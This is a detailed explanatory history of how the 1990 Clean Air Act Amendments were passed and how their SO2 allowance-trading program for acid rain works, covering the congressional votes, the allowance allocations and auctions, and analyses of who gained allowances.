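Resources' *Breaking the Deadlock on Acid Rain Control* estimates that halving emissions to protect sensitive ecosystems would mean cutting 13.4 million tons from the total projected for 2000, or 11 million if only the eastern states made the cut. Bush's proposed cut, about 12 million tons on the same basis, was in that range. But the estimate assumes that acid falls in direct proportion to emissions, and scientists were unsure how much sulfur the ecosystems could tolerate. The administration does not seem to have reached its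 number this way. Its analysts looked almost entirely at costs, and the only benefits they considered were to the natural environment, such as lakes and forests. They missed the much larger benefit to human health.

Bush announced the plan on June 12, 1989, and thanked Project 88 for "bringing creative solutions to long-standing problems". The acid rain proposal centered on tradable permits. He sent Congress the full bill on July 21. In 1990 the policy magazine *Regulation* called him the first national politician to put market-based reforms at the center of his environmental proposals.

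### A license to pollute

Many utilities were wary of the plan, even though it let them choose the cheapest way to comply. Buying allowances meant trusting a piece of paper issued by the government. Executives guessed that allowances might cost $500 to $1,000 a ton and that the program could cost utilities $5 billion to $25 billion a year. Independent power producers and fast-growing utilities would need to buy allowances for new plants, and they feared that established companies would hoard theirs and refuse to sell at any price. If that happened, the cap would still limit pollution, but the savings from trading would disappear and newcomers might be unable to build.

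Many environmental groups objected on moral grounds. They saw a tradable allowance as a license to pollute, and argued that a company that could afford enough allowances would never have to clean up. At a lunch held by the Environmental Law Institute, the chair of the Sierra Club called the right to pollute "immoral". Heinz's aide Andrew McElwaine remembers him replying that companies had always had that right and "now we're going to charge them for it."

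It was a good line but only partly true. Power plants had long emitted SO2 without paying for it, at least within the existing limits, so the first half was fair. But the administration intended to give utilities most of their allowances free, so they would pay only for tons beyond their allotment. A company that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, but most people wouldn't call that being charged. Wirth's answer was more careful. He told environmentalists that the country was not going to eliminate pollution, and that the political decision was how much to allow and where. A conventional emission limit also permits some pollution, so the moral objection would apply to that too, unless critics thought that selling the permission made it worse.

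Krupp says many environmentalists assumed that a market would create loopholes and that anything painful for industry must be good for the environment. The Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, debated a motion to censure EDF. Krupp described EDF's offense as a "twofold sin" because it had talked to a Republican White House and promoted a heretical idea.

According to Joskow and Schmalensee, White House officials had hoped that EDF's support would protect them from "knee-jerk antimarket attacks" by other environmental groups. The censure motion shows that EDF could not win over its allies. Reilly complained that most members of the coalition privately recognized that the bill was progressive but called it weak for tactical reasons. EDF's support may have mattered more in Congress. Several former Bush officials told Chan and colleagues that the trading program could not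 have passed without the credibility EDF gave it among environmentalists. Krupp attended the same workshop, so anyone there was unlikely to play down EDF's role.

Project 88 was useful in the same way. Porter recalled telling skeptical Democrats on the Senate environment committee to read it so they could see that the idea had support outside the administration. He thought having a Democratic senator's name on it gave people "some cover" for supporting a Republican president's plan.

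## How Congress passed the law in 1990

The bill that Bush sent to Congress in July 1989 had seven titles (the main divisions of an American law). Only one dealt with acid rain, through the permit market. The others covered smog, car exhaust, toxic chemicals, permits, enforcement and miscellaneous matters.

Most of these titles relied on conventional rules. The toxic chemicals title set technology-based standards for any plant that emitted 10 tons a year of a listed chemical, or 25 tons of several combined. The smog title, in its final form, sorted polluted areas into five classes, from "marginal" to "extreme", and gave them between 3 and 20 years to meet the national ozone standard, according to the summary in Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 636*. The bill had a few market features outside the acid rain title, including tradable credits for cleaner fuels, but a member who disliked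 government telling companies what to do would have objected to much of the rest.

### Two very different committees

John Dingell, who had spent years blocking clean air bills, introduced this one on July 27, 1989, with 146 cosponsors. In September he agreed on new car exhaust standards with his old opponent Henry Waxman and with Norman Lent, the senior Republican on his committee, and this compromise got the bill moving in the House. The final law used those standards with some changes, according to *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Garrett and Winner, 1992). On October 11, Waxman's subcommittee approved its share of the bill by 21 votes to 0.

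The acid rain title went to a different subcommittee, chaired by Philip Sharp of Indiana, who opposed strict controls on old plants unless other regions shared the cost. He held it until March 1990, then sent it to the full committee without amending it.

The Senate's Environment and Public Works Committee was much friendlier to acid rain controls than Dingell's committee. Joskow and Schmalensee point out that five of its 16 members came from New England, compared with two of the 43 on Dingell's committee. None of the Senate committee's members came from the states with the highest SO2 emissions or from the largest eastern coal producers, while Dingell's committee had members from both. The Senate chairman, Quentin Burdick of North Dakota, took little interest in environmental policy, so the work fell to a subcommittee under Max Baucus, a Democrat from Montana. Montana mined and burned low-sulfur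 coal and had lost out under the 1977 law.

Baucus started from his own bill, S. 1630, instead of the president's, but his subcommittee used an acid rain title based on the president's proposal. The full committee approved the bill 15 to 1 on November 16.

The committee's bill also seemed to give western states something they had wanted for a decade, the repeal of the "percent reduction" rule, which forced new plants to install scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, insisted on the repeal, and his provision survived into the final law but had no effect. It required EPA to write a new standard within three years, but barred that standard from letting any plant emit more than the old one allowed. Only a plant with a scrubber could be sure of meeting that condition. Joskow and Schmalensee call this a "Catch-22", and EPA had still not issued a replacement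 as of January 1998.

### The veto threat

On January 19, 1990, four days before the Senate took up S. 1630, Bush wrote to Robert Dole, the Republican leader, threatening to veto the bill because of its cost. Senators spent the rest of the month arguing, mostly about money, over a second round of car exhaust standards, the health risks that would remain after factories had installed the required controls, and SO2 from utilities. George Mitchell, the majority leader, withdrew the bill from the floor on February 1.

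Mitchell then held a month of closed-door talks with administration officials and other senators to bring the bill's cost down to a level the White House would accept. Any senator could attend, and many from the states with the most at stake came when the talks turned to acid rain.

The negotiators moved both acid rain deadlines up by a year, to 1995 and 2000, which required larger cuts in those years than Bush had proposed. But Byrd and other senators from high-sulfur coal states won bonus allowances for utilities that installed scrubbers instead of switching to low-sulfur coal. These allowances gave high-sulfur coal some protection at no cost to the Treasury, and they canceled out the extra cut in 1995. Other provisions offset the extra cut in 2000 over the following ten years.

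The two sides announced a deal on March 1, and Mitchell brought the new version to the floor on March 5. He and Dole then had to defend it against environmentalists who thought it was too weak and pro-business senators who thought it was too expensive. "Do we want to make statements or do we want to make law?" Mitchell asked, according to the Roanoke Times.

### The Byrd amendment

The greatest threat to the deal was a proposal to help coal miners. Many high-sulfur mines in West Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Illinois and Indiana would probably close as utilities switched to low-sulfur coal. Byrd proposed to retrain miners who lost their jobs and pay them part of their former earnings and benefits for up to three years. Other workers who lost their jobs because of the law would get smaller benefits for up to a year.

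In early March, Byrd's plan would have cost $700 million over four years, and Tim Wirth, the Colorado senator behind Project 88, thought Byrd had the votes. Byrd had cut the cost to $500 million by the time the Senate voted on March 29.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) that estimates of how many miners the law would put out of work ran from 3,000 to 5,000, while Byrd expected at least 14,000 by some time after 2000. EPA thought 15,000 high-sulfur mining jobs could disappear by 2000, according to the Bangor Daily News, which put a miner's average pay at $36,000 a year. The whole $500 million would have given 5,000 miners $100,000 each, or nearly three years' pay, but 15,000 miners only about $33,000 each. If EPA was right, either the benefits would have been small or the cost would have risen well past $500 million.

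Byrd argued that if the administration could ask for $500 million in urgent aid for Panama and $300 million for Nicaragua, it was only fair to help American workers too. Mitchell and Dole replied that workers in other industries would also lose jobs and would get much less than the miners. Dole asked what would happen to someone whom J. C. Penney laid off because the miners had lost their jobs. He and Mitchell offered a cheaper plan, modeled on an existing program for workers hurt by foreign trade. It would have covered many kinds of workers and paid more to those in coal mining and in areas of high unemployment.

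Byrd now chaired the Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending, and he used that power and his long relationships with other Democrats to win votes. Spark Matsunaga of Hawaii, who had prostate cancer, came to the floor in a wheelchair to support him. The White House lobbied just as hard. Republican sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bush had phoned nine senators shortly before the vote.

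During the roll call, John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, phoned Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat who had planned to vote with Byrd. Biden asked whether Bush would veto the bill if it included the amendment. Sununu guaranteed that Bush would, and Biden voted no. Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican, first voted for the amendment, then switched after a long discussion with Republican leaders.

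The amendment lost by 50 votes to 49. Democrats backed Byrd against their own leader by 38 to 16, and Republicans opposed him by 34 to 11. Either switch was enough to decide the result, since one changed vote would have given Byrd a 50 to 49 win. The Los Angeles Times suggested that bad weather may also have mattered, because it delayed the flight of J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat who would have supported Byrd. But his vote would only have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie.

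Most senators voted in line with their states' coal interests. Every Republican from a coal-producing state in the Midwest or Appalachia voted for the amendment, except John Warner of Virginia. Thad Cochran of Mississippi and James McClure of Idaho also voted for it, and Symms tried to, though none of these three Republicans represented high-sulfur miners. All three were among the 20 senators whom the main labor federation rated lowest over their careers, and among the ten whom the League of Conservation Voters rated lowest for 1989–90. Joskow and Schmalensee think it most plausible that the three wanted the amendment to pass so that Bush would have to veto the whole bill.

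The three senators' votes on the clean air bill itself, five days later, partly support this. McClure and Symms voted against the bill, as one would expect if they had hoped to kill it, but Cochran voted for it. He may have helped Byrd because few senators want to disappoint the chairman of the Appropriations Committee. Sununu's veto threat lost Byrd the vote of Biden, who wanted a clean air law. If Joskow and Schmalensee are right about McClure and Symms, the threat also made Byrd's amendment more attractive to senators who did not want one.

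### The Senate vote

The Senate accepted 111 other amendments between March 5 and April 3. Many were small favors or had little obvious connection to clean air. Senators ordered a study of magnetic levitation trains, allowed a trash-burning steam plant in Tennessee, and dropped a study of methane from livestock. The bill stayed close to the March deal, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990), although the oil industry lost a fight over a requirement for cleaner gasoline.

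A dispute over permits and enforcement came closer to breaking the deal. Don Nickles, an Oklahoma Republican, and Howell Heflin, an Alabama Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have shielded companies from some cleanup requirements and limited citizens' right to sue polluters. Opponents tried to set it aside on March 27 and failed by 47 to 50, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Permits and Enforcement and Citizen Suit Provisions* (1990), but the Senate then rejected the amendment.

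On April 3 the Senate passed the bill 89 to 11. Republicans supported it 39 to 6 (87 percent) and Democrats 50 to 5 (91 percent), according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55*, so a senator's party said almost nothing about how he or she would vote. These senators voted no:

| Party | Senators |
|---|---|
| Democrats | Robert Byrd and Jay Rockefeller (West Virginia), Alan Dixon and Paul Simon (Illinois), John Glenn (Ohio) |
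| Republicans | James McClure and Steve Symms (Idaho), Jake Garn (Utah), Jesse Helms (North Carolina), Don Nickles (Oklahoma), Malcolm Wallop (Wyoming) |

All five Democrats came from states where high-sulfur coal was important. Acid rain probably doesn't explain most of the Republican votes. Idaho had no fossil-fuel power plants, and the plants in Utah, Oklahoma and Wyoming were clean enough that the law classed all three as "clean states". Their senators more likely objected to the rest of the bill, or to environmental regulation in general.

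Not every senator voted along regional lines, however. Both Indiana senators voted for the bill despite their state's high emissions, and so did Ohio's other senator, Howard Metzenbaum.

### The House vote

Dingell's full committee approved the House bill 42 to 1 on May 17, 1990. The bill kept Bush's start dates for the acid rain program, which were a year later than the Senate's, and like the Senate bill it rewarded the use of scrubbers. Under the rules for the floor debate, members could offer only listed amendments or ones that Dingell, Waxman, and the Republicans Lent and Edward Madigan all accepted.

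The House still voted 274 to 146 on May 23 to adopt a program for displaced workers proposed by Bob Wise, a West Virginia Democrat. It was open to anyone who lost a job, or at least 20 percent of their hours, because of the Clean Air Act. It offered up to six extra months of unemployment payments and two years of help with retraining, and would cost up to $250 million over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The program cost half as much as Byrd's amendment and gave miners no special treatment, which answered the main objections Mitchell and Dole had made.

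The Labor Department had spent little of the program's money by May 1995, less than $29 million. The low spending might mean the law eliminated fewer jobs than people feared, but the first stage of the SO2 program had only begun that January.

The House passed the whole bill the same day, 401 to 21. Accounts of the vote put support at 87 percent of Republicans and 96 percent of Democrats. Those percentages must count absent members as well, because 13 percent of the roughly 175 House Republicans is about 23 people, more than the total number of no votes. William Dannemeyer, a California Republican who opposed the bill, said it would send jobs abroad and proposed renaming it the "Third World Redevelopment Act of 1990".

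### What each chamber won

The two bills then went to a conference committee, which had to merge them into one. Nine senators and 138 representatives, more than a quarter of Congress, served on it. Each bill was about 700 pages long. The conferees first met on July 13 and finished on October 22, weeks after Congress had planned to adjourn.

Garrett and Winner go through the result title by title. The table covers the main ones.

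| Title | Subject | Whose version the conferees used |
|---|---|---|
| I | Smog and other local air standards | House |
| II | Cars and fuels | Mixed, with the House's first-stage exhaust standards |
| III | Toxic chemicals | Mixed |
| IV | Acid rain | Senate, with the House's rules on permits |
| V | Permits for large polluters | House, with changes |
| VI | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Mixed |
| VII | Enforcement | House, with some changes |
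| XI | Aid to displaced workers | House, with some changes |

The Senate got its way on acid rain and the House on most of the rest, which looks like a trade. Dingell's committee had spent months on cars and smog, while the senators who had worked on the bill, several of them New Englanders, cared more about acid rain. This outcome hurt the Midwest, because the states with the dirtiest plants had far more members on the House committee than on the Senate one. Their utilities would have to start cutting emissions in 1995 instead of 1996.

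Congress itself added the title on ozone-depleting chemicals. These chemicals, used in products such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers, break down the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Both chambers voted to phase them out, roughly on the timetable of the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty.

### Why acid rain drew less attention

Acid rain had been one of the main obstacles to a new law in the 1980s, but in 1990 it caused less trouble than the bill's other titles. Between March 6 and April 3 the Senate took 24 recorded votes on clean air amendments. At most five concerned acid rain or what power plants would pay for it. These included the vote on Byrd's plan and one on a tax credit for equipment to reduce acid rain, which the Senate set aside. None of the 24 votes was on replacing the allowance market with ordinary rules.

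Congress and the White House had less to argue about on acid rain than on the rest of the bill. The Senate committee took its acid rain title from Bush, but he threatened a veto over the cost of the whole bill. The administration expected the Senate bill to cost $20 billion a year, while EPA's 1990 estimate for the acid rain program was $6.1 billion, according to Chan and colleagues. Most of the cost therefore came from other titles, which affected car makers, oil refiners, chemical companies and commuters in smoggy cities as well as utilities.

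Senators could also settle many of their complaints about acid rain with allowances. On the last day, they approved a single package of extra allowances for small city-owned utilities, for utilities in Florida and Ohio, and for one company each in Michigan and Wisconsin. Neither chamber ever voted on the overall distribution. A senator could usually get more allowances for a local utility in a negotiation, whereas seeking weaker exhaust standards meant arguing for dirtier cars in public.

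Allowances were complicated, and few people outside the utilities followed the details, which may have helped the market survive. This also makes the final votes harder to interpret, because members could support the law without having thought much about trading.

### The final votes

Each chamber voted on the conference version in late October. Each had the same number of yes votes as in the spring, so the two sets of figures are easy to confuse.

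| Chamber | Its own bill | The final version from conference |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 89–11 (April 3, 1990) | 89–10 (October 27, 1990) |
| House | 401–21 (May 23, 1990) | 401–25 (October 26, 1990) |

The party percentages above belong to the spring votes.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *New Clean Air Act Passed by House After 10 Years* (1990) that Daniel Weiss, a Sierra Club lobbyist, called the House vote "a red-letter day that was 10 years in the making". About a year earlier, the club's chair had called the right to pollute immoral. The law's other titles gave the club enough reason to celebrate it, whatever the club thought of allowances.

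Members of Congress still disagreed about what the law meant after they passed it. The conferees' official explanation of the 328-page law was only 15 pages long. Before and after the final votes, members added their own accounts of its meaning to the Congressional Record, mostly on cars, fuels and toxic chemicals, and some of these contradicted each other.

Bush signed the law on November 15, 1990. In a statement that day, William Reilly said the "attractiveness of these innovative features", meaning the market provisions, had helped the president break the deadlock (EPA 1990). But Reilly was praising his own administration's bill, and two other obstacles were gone by then. Dingell had reached an agreement on cars, and Byrd was no longer Senate majority leader.

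## How the SO2 allowance program works

When Bush signed the law, people expected its SO2 allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running, according to Joskow and Schmalensee. Congress gave almost all of them free to companies that already owned power plants. EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015) reproduces the rules, which set how many allowances there are, who gets them and what companies must do with them.

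### Which plants, and how many tons

The program treats each boiler or turbine as a separate unit. Phase I ran from 1995 through 1999 and applied to 263 units at 110 plants in 21 states. These units had a capacity of at least 100 megawatts and emitted more than 2.5 pounds of SO2 per million Btu (mmBtu) of fuel. The law lists each one with its yearly allowances, from 760 for a small unit in Ohio to 94,840 for one in Tennessee. Together they received about 5.7 million allowances a year.

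Phase II began in 2000 and covers nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the 48 contiguous states, except the smallest units. Factories, smelters and other industrial sources can join voluntarily. Most were much smaller than power plants, and the government had no consistent record of their past emissions to base an allocation on.

Starting in 2000, EPA may give existing plants 8.90 million allowances a year. Another 50,000 go to Phase I units in ten states, mostly in the Midwest and the South, which brings the permanent annual cap to 8.95 million tons. Congress also allowed up to 530,000 temporary bonus allowances a year through 2009, so the annual total for those ten years was about 9.4 million.

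### From allocation to penalty

EPA keeps a computer account for each unit and deposits its allowances there. The owner can use, sell or save them. Anyone else can hold allowances too. Brokers bought some in the hope that the price would rise, and environmentalists bought some so that no plant could use them. EPA doesn't judge whether a trade is a good idea. A sale takes effect once both parties have signed a notice and EPA has recorded it.

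Every smokestack must have a monitor that continuously measures emissions. EPA needs an accurate count of tons because an error would create or destroy allowances, so its regulations make it expensive for a company to let its monitors become inaccurate.

After the end of each year, a company has 30 days to show that each unit's account holds enough allowances to cover its emissions. EPA then cancels the allowances used. A company that comes up short automatically owes $2,000 for each missing ton, adjusted for inflation, and must also make up the missing tons later. If allowances sell for $200, a company that is 1,000 tons short could have bought enough to comply for $200,000. Instead, it owes $2 million before the inflation adjustment and must still make up the 1,000 tons.

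Companies may save unused allowances for any later year ("banking") but may not borrow from future years. The cap limits the number of allowances EPA issues, so emissions can exceed 8.95 million tons in a year when companies use banked allowances. Total emissions over time still can't exceed the total number of allowances.

A unit that shuts down keeps receiving its allowances. Its owner can sell them, which removes one reason to keep an old plant running. A new plant generally gets none and must buy them. Joskow and Schmalensee found that Congress added two Wisconsin units to the Phase I list although they had closed in 1988, which gave their owners allowances to sell.

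A plant must still meet the older limits on SO2 in local air however many allowances it buys, so it cannot legally make the air nearby unhealthy. The law does not protect a lake several hundred miles downwind in the same way.

### Not a property right

Under the law, an allowance is a "limited authorization" to emit that "does not constitute a property right". Congress can therefore reduce the number of allowances, or abolish them, without compensating the holders. This partly answered environmentalists who feared that the program would give companies a permanent right to pollute.

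But a market needs buyers who believe their allowances will last. A utility deciding whether to spend $100 million on a scrubber wants to know that it can still sell its spare allowances in ten years. Joskow and Schmalensee write that in every other respect the government treated allowances as property. EPA allocated them for years beyond 2010 to reassure companies, and Joskow and Schmalensee expected this to make it politically difficult for Congress to change the allocations later.

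### One unit, three choices

Suppose a coal unit burned an average of 20 million mmBtu of fuel a year from 1985 through 1987, the law's baseline period. If it emits 4 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu, its annual emissions are 20 million × 4 ÷ 2,000, or 40,000 tons.

A generating unit with baseline fuel use of 20 million mmBtu a year gets 25,000 one-ton allowances in Phase I, based on a rate of 2.5 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu. In Phase II the rate falls to 1.2 pounds, which gives 12,000 allowances. EPA then applies the "ratchet", which cuts every unit's basic allocation by the same proportion to bring the total down to the cap. The formulas in the law added up to 9.876 million allowances and the limit was 8.90 million, so the unit ends up with about 10,800.

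The owner can buy the missing allowances, switch to coal with less sulfur, or install a scrubber. Burtraw and Swift (1996) estimate in *A New Standard of Performance* that adding a scrubber to a typical existing plant costs about $305 for each ton removed, in 1985 dollars. At that price, a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the SO2 costs about $11 million a year and leaves 4,000 tons. If the owner can also buy coal that emits only 1.2 pounds per mmBtu for an extra 30 cents per mmBtu, switching costs $6 million a year and leaves 12,000 tons.

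The price of an allowance was hard to predict. Joskow and Schmalensee use an expected price of $200 to value Phase I allowances. In a 1990 study for EPA, the consulting firm ICF projected that cutting the last ton under the Phase II cap would cost $572. The table uses allowance prices of $200 and $570. Each cost in the table is the cost of cutting emissions plus the cost of any allowances the owner buys, or minus the value of any left over.

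| Choice | Tons emitted | Phase I, at $200 | Phase I, at $570 | Phase II, at $200 | Phase II, at $570 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy allowances | 40,000 | $3.0 million | $8.6 million | $5.8 million | $16.6 million |
| Cleaner coal | 12,000 | $3.4 million | gains $1.4 million | $6.2 million | $6.7 million |
| Scrubber | 4,000 | $6.8 million | gains $1.0 million | $9.6 million | $7.1 million |

At an allowance price of $200, buying allowances is cheapest in both phases, and at $570 cleaner coal is cheapest in both. The owner loses more than half its free allowances in Phase II, which costs it money but, because of the independence property, doesn't change its best choice. Cleaner coal is cheaper than buying allowances once they cost more than about $214, and a scrubber is cheaper than cleaner coal only above about $620.

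Banking lets an owner save allowances from the first phase and use them in the second. If the owner switches to cleaner coal in 1995 and saves its 13,000 spare allowances each year, it has 65,000 by 2000. That is enough to go back to the old coal for a little over two years without buying more allowances.

### How the scrubber bonus changed the choice

In this example, few owners would choose a scrubber, which is why Byrd and his allies held out for a special reward for installing one. Congress set aside up to 3.5 million Phase I allowances for units that installed equipment to remove 90 percent of their SO2.

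An owner who committed to a scrubber could delay the cut for two years. For 1995 and 1996, the owner received enough extra allowances to cover the gap between the unit's emissions and its normal allocation, a gap of 15,000 a year for the unit above. From 1997 through 1999, the owner could get extra allowances up to the difference between the unit's emissions at 1.2 pounds per mmBtu and its emissions with the scrubber running, which is 12,000 minus 4,000, or 8,000 a year. Over the five years, the bonus comes to as many as 54,000 allowances, worth $10.8 million at $200 each.

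Buying allowances for two years and then running a scrubber for three would cost the owner about $26.3 million over Phase I without the bonus and $15.5 million with it. The lower figure is less than the $17 million for cleaner coal and only slightly more than the $15 million for buying allowances throughout. The bonus was therefore large enough to change an owner's choice in Phase I. But it ended in 1999, and with allowances at $200 the scrubber would again cost $3.4 million a year more than cleaner coal.

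EPA handled applications in the order they arrived until the reserve ran out. Utilities in Ohio got the most, an average of about 167,000 allowances a year, followed by those in Tennessee, Indiana and West Virginia. Illinois utilities got none, although Congress had expected them to apply. State regulators would not promise Illinois Power in advance that it could recover the cost of scrubbers from its customers, so the company bought allowances instead.

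Owners who replaced an old boiler with an approved clean coal technology could get up to four more years to meet their Phase II limits, according to EPA.

### The auction

Congress added an auction, which was not in Bush's original proposal, to reassure companies that feared nobody would sell them allowances. EPA holds back about 2.8 percent of each unit's allowances and sells them every March. The unit above would lose about 700 of its 25,000 Phase I allowances this way. EPA divides the proceeds among the units, so the government makes no money.

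*Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1996) describes EPA's annual allowance auctions. Each year EPA auctioned allowances for immediate use (50,000 a year at first and 150,000 in the later years of Phase I) and another 100,000 that no one could use for seven years, which helped companies planning new plants. It also offered 25,000 a year at a fixed price of $1,500, adjusted for inflation, as insurance in case the market failed, and independent power producers had first claim on these. Nobody bought any of them in the early years because the market price was far lower.

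The auction design came out of an argument between House and Senate staff. House staff represented Midwestern states that expected to have allowances to sell, so they wanted the highest possible price. They insisted that each winning bidder pay its own bid, rather than all winners paying the same price. Suppose three utilities would pay up to $300, $250 and $200 for an allowance. House staff assumed that the utilities would bid those amounts and the sellers would collect every dollar. But a utility that expects $210 to win has no reason to bid $300. Schmalensee, who was working for the administration, spent hours trying to explain this, and the House staff accused him of not understanding basic economics.

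Senate staff and the administration wanted all winning bidders at an auction to pay a single price. State regulators can refuse to let a utility recover costs they consider careless, and they could easily fault a utility that had paid more than another at the same auction. Senate staff also wanted to sell allowances in bundles covering many years, since a new plant needs them for decades. House staff wanted to sell each year's allowances separately to provoke what they called a "feeding frenzy". The House won on both points.

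The economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott later criticized how EPA handled allowances that private owners offered at the same auction. EPA matched the seller with the lowest asking price to the highest remaining bidder, who paid the full bid. If the remaining bids are $250 and $200, a seller asking $150 receives $250 and a seller asking $190 receives only $200. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask for less than their allowances are worth to them, and the auction prices might mislead everyone else.

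Joskow and his colleagues, including Schmalensee, accept that the auction's flaws could matter if companies could trade only there. But companies could also trade privately, through brokers or directly with each other, and most did. Joskow and his colleagues found that the flaws did not affect market prices. Schmalensee had opposed some of the House's design, so he had no obvious motive to defend it.

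### Thirty special provisions

The auction covered only a small part of the allowances. The larger political question was how to divide the free ones, which Congress handled much as it handles tax breaks.

Phase I allocations were fairly simple, but 44 units received allocations that differed from the 2.5-pound rule by more than 1 percent, often because EPA later had better data. Late in the conference, negotiators added 200,000 allowances a year for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. They excluded three plants that sold most of their power to federal uranium facilities at cost plus a margin, so allowances for those plants would mostly have benefited the government. Ohio received about 58,000 more allowances a year than it would have under an even application of the formula, Indiana 47,000 more and Illinois 25,000 more. At $200 each, Ohio's gain was worth about $11.6 million a year.

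Phase II has about 30 provisions in eight dense pages. Many seem neutral until someone checks which plants qualify. To do this, Joskow and Schmalensee sorted every unit by the rules that applied to it and looked for rules with very few beneficiaries.

| Who qualifies under the law | Who that was |
|---|---|
| Large units burning lignite, a low-grade coal, in a state where all areas met federal air standards | Five units in North Dakota |
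| Small units in service before 1966, at a utility with 250 to 450 megawatts of capacity and fewer than 78,000 customers | Two units in Springfield, Missouri |
| Units of a utility that sells electricity, steam and natural gas in a city and one neighboring county, or of a state authority serving the same area | 48 units in New York |
| Units in a state whose population grew more than 25 percent from 1980 to 1988 and that had over 30 million kilowatts of capacity | 134 units in Florida |

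Senator Quentin Burdick of North Dakota, who chaired the Senate environment committee, secured his state's provision. Dingell seems to have helped Detroit Edison in the same way. But Missouri's provision benefited the district of a first-term Republican who was not on Dingell's committee, and Florida had little formal power over the bill. Bob Graham, Florida's Democratic senator, won the state as many as 40,000 allowances a year. Republican leaders then insisted on another Florida provision so that the state's Republican senator, Connie Mack, could take credit for something.

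Larger groups of states also received allowances. Governors of "clean" states, where power plants emitted no more than 0.8 pounds of SO2 per mmBtu on average, could claim a share of 125,000 bonus allowances a year through 2009. The 50,000 extra allowances went to ten dirtier states. Joskow and Schmalensee call both provisions an effort to "buy off" organized groups, though they see nothing unusual in this. EPA's data just make the beneficiaries easier to identify than they would be in the tax code.

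### Why the favors didn't raise the cap

In many laws, favors like these add up to higher spending or weaker limits. The negotiators who wrote the Senate bill added the ratchet when they saw how many such requests were coming. It was uncontroversial, and Congress kept it.

If Congress granted Florida's utilities another 40,000 basic allowances a year, total claims would rise from 9.876 million to 9.916 million, and EPA would have to reduce every allocation slightly more to stay within the 8.90 million limit. The coal unit in the example above would lose about 44 allowances, worth less than $9,000 at $200 each. Florida's utilities would gain $8 million at the expense of utilities elsewhere, but no plant outside the state would lose enough to make opposing the change worthwhile. Total emissions would stay the same, so the lakes would not be harmed.

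Any company's gain in basic allowances thus had to come from the others. The ratchet also discouraged attacks on particular companies. If a senator took 1,000 allowances away from a rival's utility, they would be spread over the whole country, and very little would come back to his own state. Negotiators therefore mostly argued for increases for their own plants, which they defended as fair treatment.

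Participants had expected the ratchet to cut allocations by less than 5 percent, but when EPA calculated the cut in basic allowances in 1992, it was almost 10 percent.

The ratchet didn't cover all allowances. The extra 50,000 allowances for the ten states were outside the 8.90 million limit, and the temporary bonuses raised total allocations until 2010. The extra 200,000 allowances for the Midwest added to Phase I emissions, which the ratchet did not govern. The permanent cap was still fixed, and no later request for basic allowances could raise it.

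Congress formally stated that the allowance program "allocates the costs" of cutting SO2 emissions among sources, according to the text on govinfo. Without a national electricity tax, any help for the Midwest would have to come mainly through allowances.

### Did the coal states get a good deal?

People often say that free allowances bought the support of the states with the most to lose. If so, those states should have received more allowances than a neutral formula would have given them. Joskow and Schmalensee tested this with EPA's data on 3,842 existing and planned units, which were detailed enough to calculate what each would have received under other rules. They concentrated on Phase II from 2000 through 2009 and compared the actual allocation with four alternatives, each with the same total:

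- Proportional reduction cuts every unit's baseline emissions by the same percentage.
- The simple rule gives each unit its baseline fuel multiplied by its 1985 emission rate or 1.2 pounds, whichever is lower, then scales the results up to the total. It resembles the core of Bush's proposal.
- The base case uses the law's main formulas, which distinguish units by fuel, age and emission rate, but leaves out the narrow special provisions.
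- Cost minimization gives each state the emissions it would have if the country met the cap as cheaply as possible, so that no state would need to trade with another.

The table gives the results by type of unit, in thousands of tons a year. It leaves out new and planned units.

| Unit's emission rate | Baseline emissions | Simple rule | Base case | Actual law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (1.2 pounds per mmBtu or more) | 13,004 | 5,375 | 4,887 | 4,745 |
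| Moderate (0.6 to 1.2) | 2,793 | 2,881 | 3,107 | 3,186 |
| Clean (below 0.6) | 363 | 394 | 772 | 864 |

Each step from the simple rule toward the actual law moved allowances from dirty units to cleaner ones. Units that ran almost entirely on natural gas emitted about 4,000 tons a year but received allowances for 50,000. Their supporters argued that these plants had burned unusually large amounts of gas during the baseline years because gas was cheap, so their emissions in those years were lower than normal.

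By state, the differences from the average of the simple rule, base case and cost minimization were large.

| State | Allowances gained or lost per year | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| California | +61,727 | +202 |
| New York | +58,992 | +28 |
| Illinois | +57,126 | +15 |
| Indiana | −14,945 | −3 |
| Kentucky | −31,359 | −8 |
| Tennessee | −50,057 | −16 |
| Pennsylvania | −88,052 | −14 |
| West Virginia | −93,666 | −18 |

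These figures imply that California received about 92,000 allowances a year for plants that had emitted about 7,000 tons. At $200 an allowance, West Virginia lost almost $19 million a year. West Virginia and Pennsylvania, which had fought acid rain bills harder than most states, lost the most. The home states of Dingell and Sharp, the two best-placed House chairmen, also did poorly in Phase II.

### Would Congress have voted for something else?

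Neither chamber voted on the allocation, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated the votes. They assumed that members would support whichever plan gave their state more allowances. In one version any difference counted, and in others members split their votes evenly when the difference was below 5 or 10 percent.

The simple rule beat proportional reduction 70 to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House, because proportional reduction would have required expensive cuts from many fairly clean states. Without trading between states, it would also have cost the country about 30 percent more than the cheapest plan, compared with 5 to 10 percent more for the other plans.

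When members counted every difference, however small, the actual law beat the simple rule 50 to 44 in the Senate but lost to it 209 to 220 in the House, and it lost to the base case in both chambers. When members ignored differences below 5 percent, the law beat the simple rule in both chambers and the base case in the House, and tied the base case 28 to 28 in the Senate.

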